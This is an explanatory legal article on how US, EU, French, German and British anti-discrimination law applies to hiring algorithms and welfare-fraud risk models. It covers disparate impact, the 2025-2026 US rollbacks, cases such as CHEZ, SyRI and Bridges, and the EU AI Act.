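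Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes how a claim proceeds:

1. The worker proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
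3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

Suppose a hiring model accepts 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is about two-thirds of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of a disparate impact, so the claim would probably pass the first step. The worker usually has to identify which part of the hiring process causes the gap. But Title VII treats the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated, which could help the worker when a model combines hundreds of variables.

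### When an accurate prediction is a defence

The 1978 guidelines let an employer defend a test by showing that its scores correlate with a measure of job performance. The correlation must normally be significant at the 5 percent level, but there is no minimum strength. With records on 2,500 workers, the smallest significant correlation is about

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2{,}500}} \approx 0.04$$

which accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance. A court could still find so weak a correlation unconvincing.

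A much stronger correlation can also be spurious. Suppose the model gives lower scores to applicants with a gap in their employment history, and the employer's current staff have these results:

| | Rated "good" by supervisors | Met their output target |
|---|---|---|
| No employment gap | 60% | 70% |
| Employment gap | 45% | 70% |

In this invented firm, many people with gaps took time off to raise children. They still leave on time to pick up their children, and supervisors give lower ratings to people who leave on time. Having children leads to both the gaps and the low ratings, so the correlation will persist in new data. An employer that measures performance by ratings could present the model as accurate and job-related, even though the gaps don't predict how much work people do. The guidelines warn employers about biased ratings, but a worker would probably need the output figures to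 show this.

Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. The invented model should fail by that standard.

The Office of Legal Counsel's standard is much easier for employers to meet. Under its June 2026 opinion, a practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that selection procedures are job-related, and would make employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. A model that predicts almost anything an employer values would meet this standard.

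The third step could still help the worker, because engineers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but produce different gaps between groups. The opinion requires specific evidence that such an alternative exists. An expert would probably need the employer's data to produce that evidence.

The opinion's main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way of finding likely intentional discrimination. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse a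 practice with an unjustified effect.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion does not change Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The opinion does affect what federal agencies enforce. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

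### Benefit programmes and the *Sandoval* ruling

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act is the more relevant law for someone whose benefit claim a model has flagged, because Title VII does not help them. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Gilman (2026) notes in *Code and Consequences*, a study of fraud-detection algorithms, that this includes most public benefit programmes.

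Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal departments' regulations had also prohibited "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. A risk model that referred one ethnic group much more often than others could have violated those regulations.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman challenged Alabama's policy of giving driving tests only in English, arguing that it had a discriminatory effect on people born abroad. The Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce the regulations prohibiting such effects. It assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After the ruling, only federal agencies could enforce them, by investigating complaints and, ultimately, threatening to withhold funding.

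### Federal departments withdraw their rules

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He also directed the attorney general to start changing all agencies' Title VI regulations.

The Department of Justice (2025) removed the provisions on effects from its regulations in December 2025. It argued that they prohibited conduct that Title VI allows and pushed organisations to consider race to avoid liability. The Department of Commerce (2026) made a similar change in April, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did so on 11 June. The Department of Education (2026) published its rule on 24 July. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that this rule took effect immediately and without public comment, which is unusual for a major change.

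The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced its own rule on 23 July. It also skipped the usual public consultation, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. The change matters most for benefits because HHS funds Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and the main federal programme of cash assistance. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only alongside other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. If a state's model referred Black claimants for extra scrutiny twice as often as others, HHS could investigate the gap, but the gap alone would no longer violate its rules.

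Critics say disparate impact presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes and stops businesses from choosing people on merit, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). Groups can have different referral rates because their true rates of fraud differ. But a difference in outcomes is only the first step of a Title VII claim, and the employer can then justify the practice.

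Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Associated Press that school districts may keep harmful policies if they know the Education Department will not investigate them. The same could be true of benefit agencies. The rollback removed the possibility that a federal department would act on a complaint under the Title VI rules on effects. *Sandoval* had already taken away people's right to sue under those rules.

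It is unclear how much protection benefit claimants had in practice. Gilman knows of no American court that has ruled on a welfare algorithm under anti-discrimination law.

### What remains in American law

Title VII still covers hiring and promotion, and federal laws on age and disability discrimination at work also allow disparate impact claims. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act does too. Credit decisions have become harder to challenge. Under President Biden, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, had indicated that lenders should look for less discriminatory versions of their models. In April 2026 the bureau issued a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations on equal access to credit. Fair housing groups sued the following month.

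Gilman writes that neither the Constitution nor statutes would protect people from unintentional discrimination in an American benefits programme. That is broadly right for race claims by individuals under federal law, but some states go further. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local government from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender, and lets people sue. California has a similar rule for programmes the state runs or funds. In those states, someone flagged by a benefit model could bring a case that *Sandoval* blocks under Title VI.

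The best-known American case about automated screening is a proposed class action against Workday, which sells software that many large employers use to sort job applications. In the case, which began in 2023, applicants allege that the software discriminated against Black people, women and people over 40. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss recent additions to the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

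Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants in other states and countries, because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators", such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

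The case shows that a company may be held responsible for a model that its customers use, but the ruling does not establish that the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. Other courts may be less willing to hold the developer responsible. In Gilman's reading of a 2026 appeal ruling, the developer of a tenant-screening tool had effectively contracted away its liability for the tool's results.

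### Electricity meters out of reach

The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines indirect discrimination as a neutral rule or practice that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule or practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The directive applies to public bodies and private companies, and covers work, education, services and social security.

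The EU's Court of Justice applied it to suspected electricity theft in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). In most places, the company CHEZ installed its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, it put them on pylons at a height of six to seven metres, saying that residents had tampered with meters and made illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop there, could not read her meter to check her bills.

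Nikolova was not Roma, but the Court ruled that she could claim protection from ethnic discrimination because she suffered from the same measure as her Roma neighbours. By the same reasoning, someone from the ethnic majority might be able to challenge a model that flags them for living in a mostly migrant district.

The Court left the final decision to a Bulgarian court but explained how to reach it. CHEZ had said that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering, and had relied on "common knowledge" instead of evidence for some of its claims. The Bulgarian court could treat this as a sign of direct discrimination. If the discrimination was only indirect, CHEZ could try to justify it. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but CHEZ had to prove that tampering had happened and remained a serious risk. The practice would still be unlawful if a less restrictive method could achieve the same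 aims, or if it did excessive harm to residents' interest in an electricity supply that did not stigmatise them and let them monitor their use.

CHEZ imposed the same measure on everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with a meter. A risk model is less crude because it also uses other facts about each person. But if the model treated living in the district as a risk factor, it would still raise every resident's score.

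The main difference from American law is who has to prove what:

| Question | Job claim under Title VII | Claim under the Race Equality Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice disadvantage the group? | The worker proves it | The claimant presents facts that suggest it |
| Is there a good reason for it? | The employer proves it | The organisation proves it |
| Would a less harmful practice work as well? | The worker proves it | The organisation proves that none would |

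Accuracy should therefore be a weaker defence in Europe. An agency could use a good hit rate to show that a model helps find fraud, but it would also have to show that it needed this particular model. That is harder to show for a model with a large gap between groups when the agency can get direct evidence, such as the absence data that Swedish employers now report.

The directive also has a serious gap, because it does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and four neighbouring countries. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, had to provide it to get a car loan. The Court found no direct or indirect ethnic discrimination, because a person's country of birth does not by itself reveal their ethnic origin and the rule did not single out a particular ethnic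 group.

A fraud model that flags foreign-born people of many origins could fall outside the directive for the same reason. Claimants may then have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention prohibits unjustified differences in treatment based on nationality in matters that its other rights cover.

### Challenges to welfare scoring

In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud.

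Gilman explains that the court treated protection from discrimination as part of this right. The authorities had used SyRI only in "problem neighbourhoods", which created a risk of unintentional discrimination against migrants and poorer people. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not check whether the safeguards were adequate. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but the claimants still won because the law did not protect people enough or let anyone verify how the system worked.

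France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, has used a scoring model since about 2010 to choose which households to check. It gives each household a score between 0 and 1. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions and published it in 2023. Low income, unemployment, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, spending a large share of income on rent, and working while receiving a disability benefit all raised the score.

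In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop CNAF from using the model. They argue that it discriminates and processes far too much personal data. CNAF has defended it as a way to find payment errors. The court had not ruled by the start of 2026.

The French case differs from most of the others because the model's variables may themselves be protected characteristics. French law has prohibited discrimination based on economic vulnerability since 2016, while EU equality law does not cover poverty. If the court applies the French ban to the model, the claimants may not need to show that low income is a proxy for ethnicity or any other protected characteristic.

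### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the design and use of AI systems, while the courts in these cases judged systems already in use. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. One applies to systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

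Another ban covers some forms of social scoring, in which a score based on people's behaviour or characteristics leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated area of life. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a benefits agency that predicts fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality or having an internet connection. This comes close to banning spurious correlations, but the guidelines do not bind courts, and an agency can usually think of a plausible connection between a variable and fraud.

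The Act allows other systems but classifies some of them as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing, migration control and public benefits. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for benefits or help to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It does not specifically mention models that only choose which claims to check, so an agency could argue that its model isn't covered. A claimant could reply that checks are how the agency decides whom to pay.

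Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct it. They must keep technical documentation and design the system so that it records its activity and people can oversee it. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Public bodies must generally assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it.

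To test for bias, developers may need data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, may not pass it on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Nationality, sex and age are not specially protected in this way, so an agency does not need this exception to test for the gaps that auditors found in Amsterdam.

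The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. The original Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The bans already apply, but a benefit claimant cannot yet rely on most of the other protections.

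Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A New Law for Yesterday"), Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticise the draft for not addressing algorithmic discrimination. They give the example of a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account when its facial recognition software failed to recognise him. They say such failures occur because marginalised groups are underrepresented in the data, which raises the software's error rates for these groups.

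That would be the reverse of a benefit agency holding too many files on a group, but in both cases members of the group have to prove more than others do. The German Act mainly covers employers and private businesses, so even the reform Lorch and Streitbörger want might do little for people a public authority selects for checks.

### British law and the duty to ask

Britain's Equality Act 2010 also prohibits indirect discrimination unless the organisation can show that its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Unlike the EU directive, the Act counts nationality as part of race. It covers public functions as well as work and services, with some exceptions, including for certain immigration decisions.

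*Essop v Home Office* (2017) makes these claims easier to bring when a model's workings are obscure. The Home Office required some staff to pass a test before promotion. Older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed less often, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the claimants had to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. They did not have to explain the gap. Someone challenging a risk model should therefore not have to identify the proxy that raised their score.

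Public bodies also have an equality duty, which requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever they carry out their functions. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used cameras in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, whom the cameras had probably scanned twice, challenged the practice.

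The manufacturer would not disclose the data it had used to train the software, so the police could not check whether some groups were underrepresented. The police had looked at the sex and ethnicity of people who triggered alerts, but the system had quickly deleted the data of everyone else, so nobody could calculate how often it wrongly flagged each group. The court ruled that the police had breached the duty because they had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that the software was biased. It said that a manufacturer's commercial secrets did not excuse a public body from its legal duty. The court also found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

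Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that the DWP will struggle to show due regard if it did not consider equality when designing its algorithms, especially if it cannot explain how they reach their results. The DWP is in a stronger position than South Wales Police were, because it has tested its Universal Credit advances model and published some of the results. The duty requires a public body to consider inequality properly, but not to eliminate every gap. A claimant who won on this ground alone might only make the DWP repeat its assessment. To have the model itself declared discriminatory, the claimant would need to claim indirect discrimination, and the DWP would then have to justify the gap.

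### Why few people bring a case

Without group data, a claimant may be unable to show a disadvantage. Britain's DWP lacks usable data on most protected characteristics, and France generally restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin. In the United States, large employers have had to send the EEOC an annual count of their workers by race, sex and type of job. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion article that opposes scrapping this count, reports that the agency voted to do so in July 2026 and invited public comments until 24 August. The counts can reveal a pattern worth investigating, although they do not show whom a hiring model rejected.

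Even when the gap is known, the agency may keep the variables secret. Counsel reports that in September 2025 a public register listed nine automated tools that the DWP used for benefits, six of them with low transparency ratings. European courts have sometimes counted secrecy against the organisation. In *Danfoss* (1989), the pay system was so opaque that workers could not tell how their employer had set their wages. The Court of Justice ruled that if women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

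The Court was more cautious in *Meister* (2012). It held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's information about the person it hired, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as evidence of discrimination. In a 2025 case about a credit score, the Court ruled that people have a right to an understandable explanation of how a fully automated decision used their data. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the two interests. A benefit agency could try to avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

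Many people don't know to ask for an explanation. Gilman writes that most American benefit claimants don't know when an algorithm has assessed them. Few job applicants have sued over hiring software, and experts told Reuters this may be partly because applicants don't know it is being used. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, with exceptions for police work, but negotiators postponed this and other duties until December 2027. People who request a Universal Credit advance can't find out from the official reviewing their request either, because the DWP does not tell its reviewers which requests the model selected.
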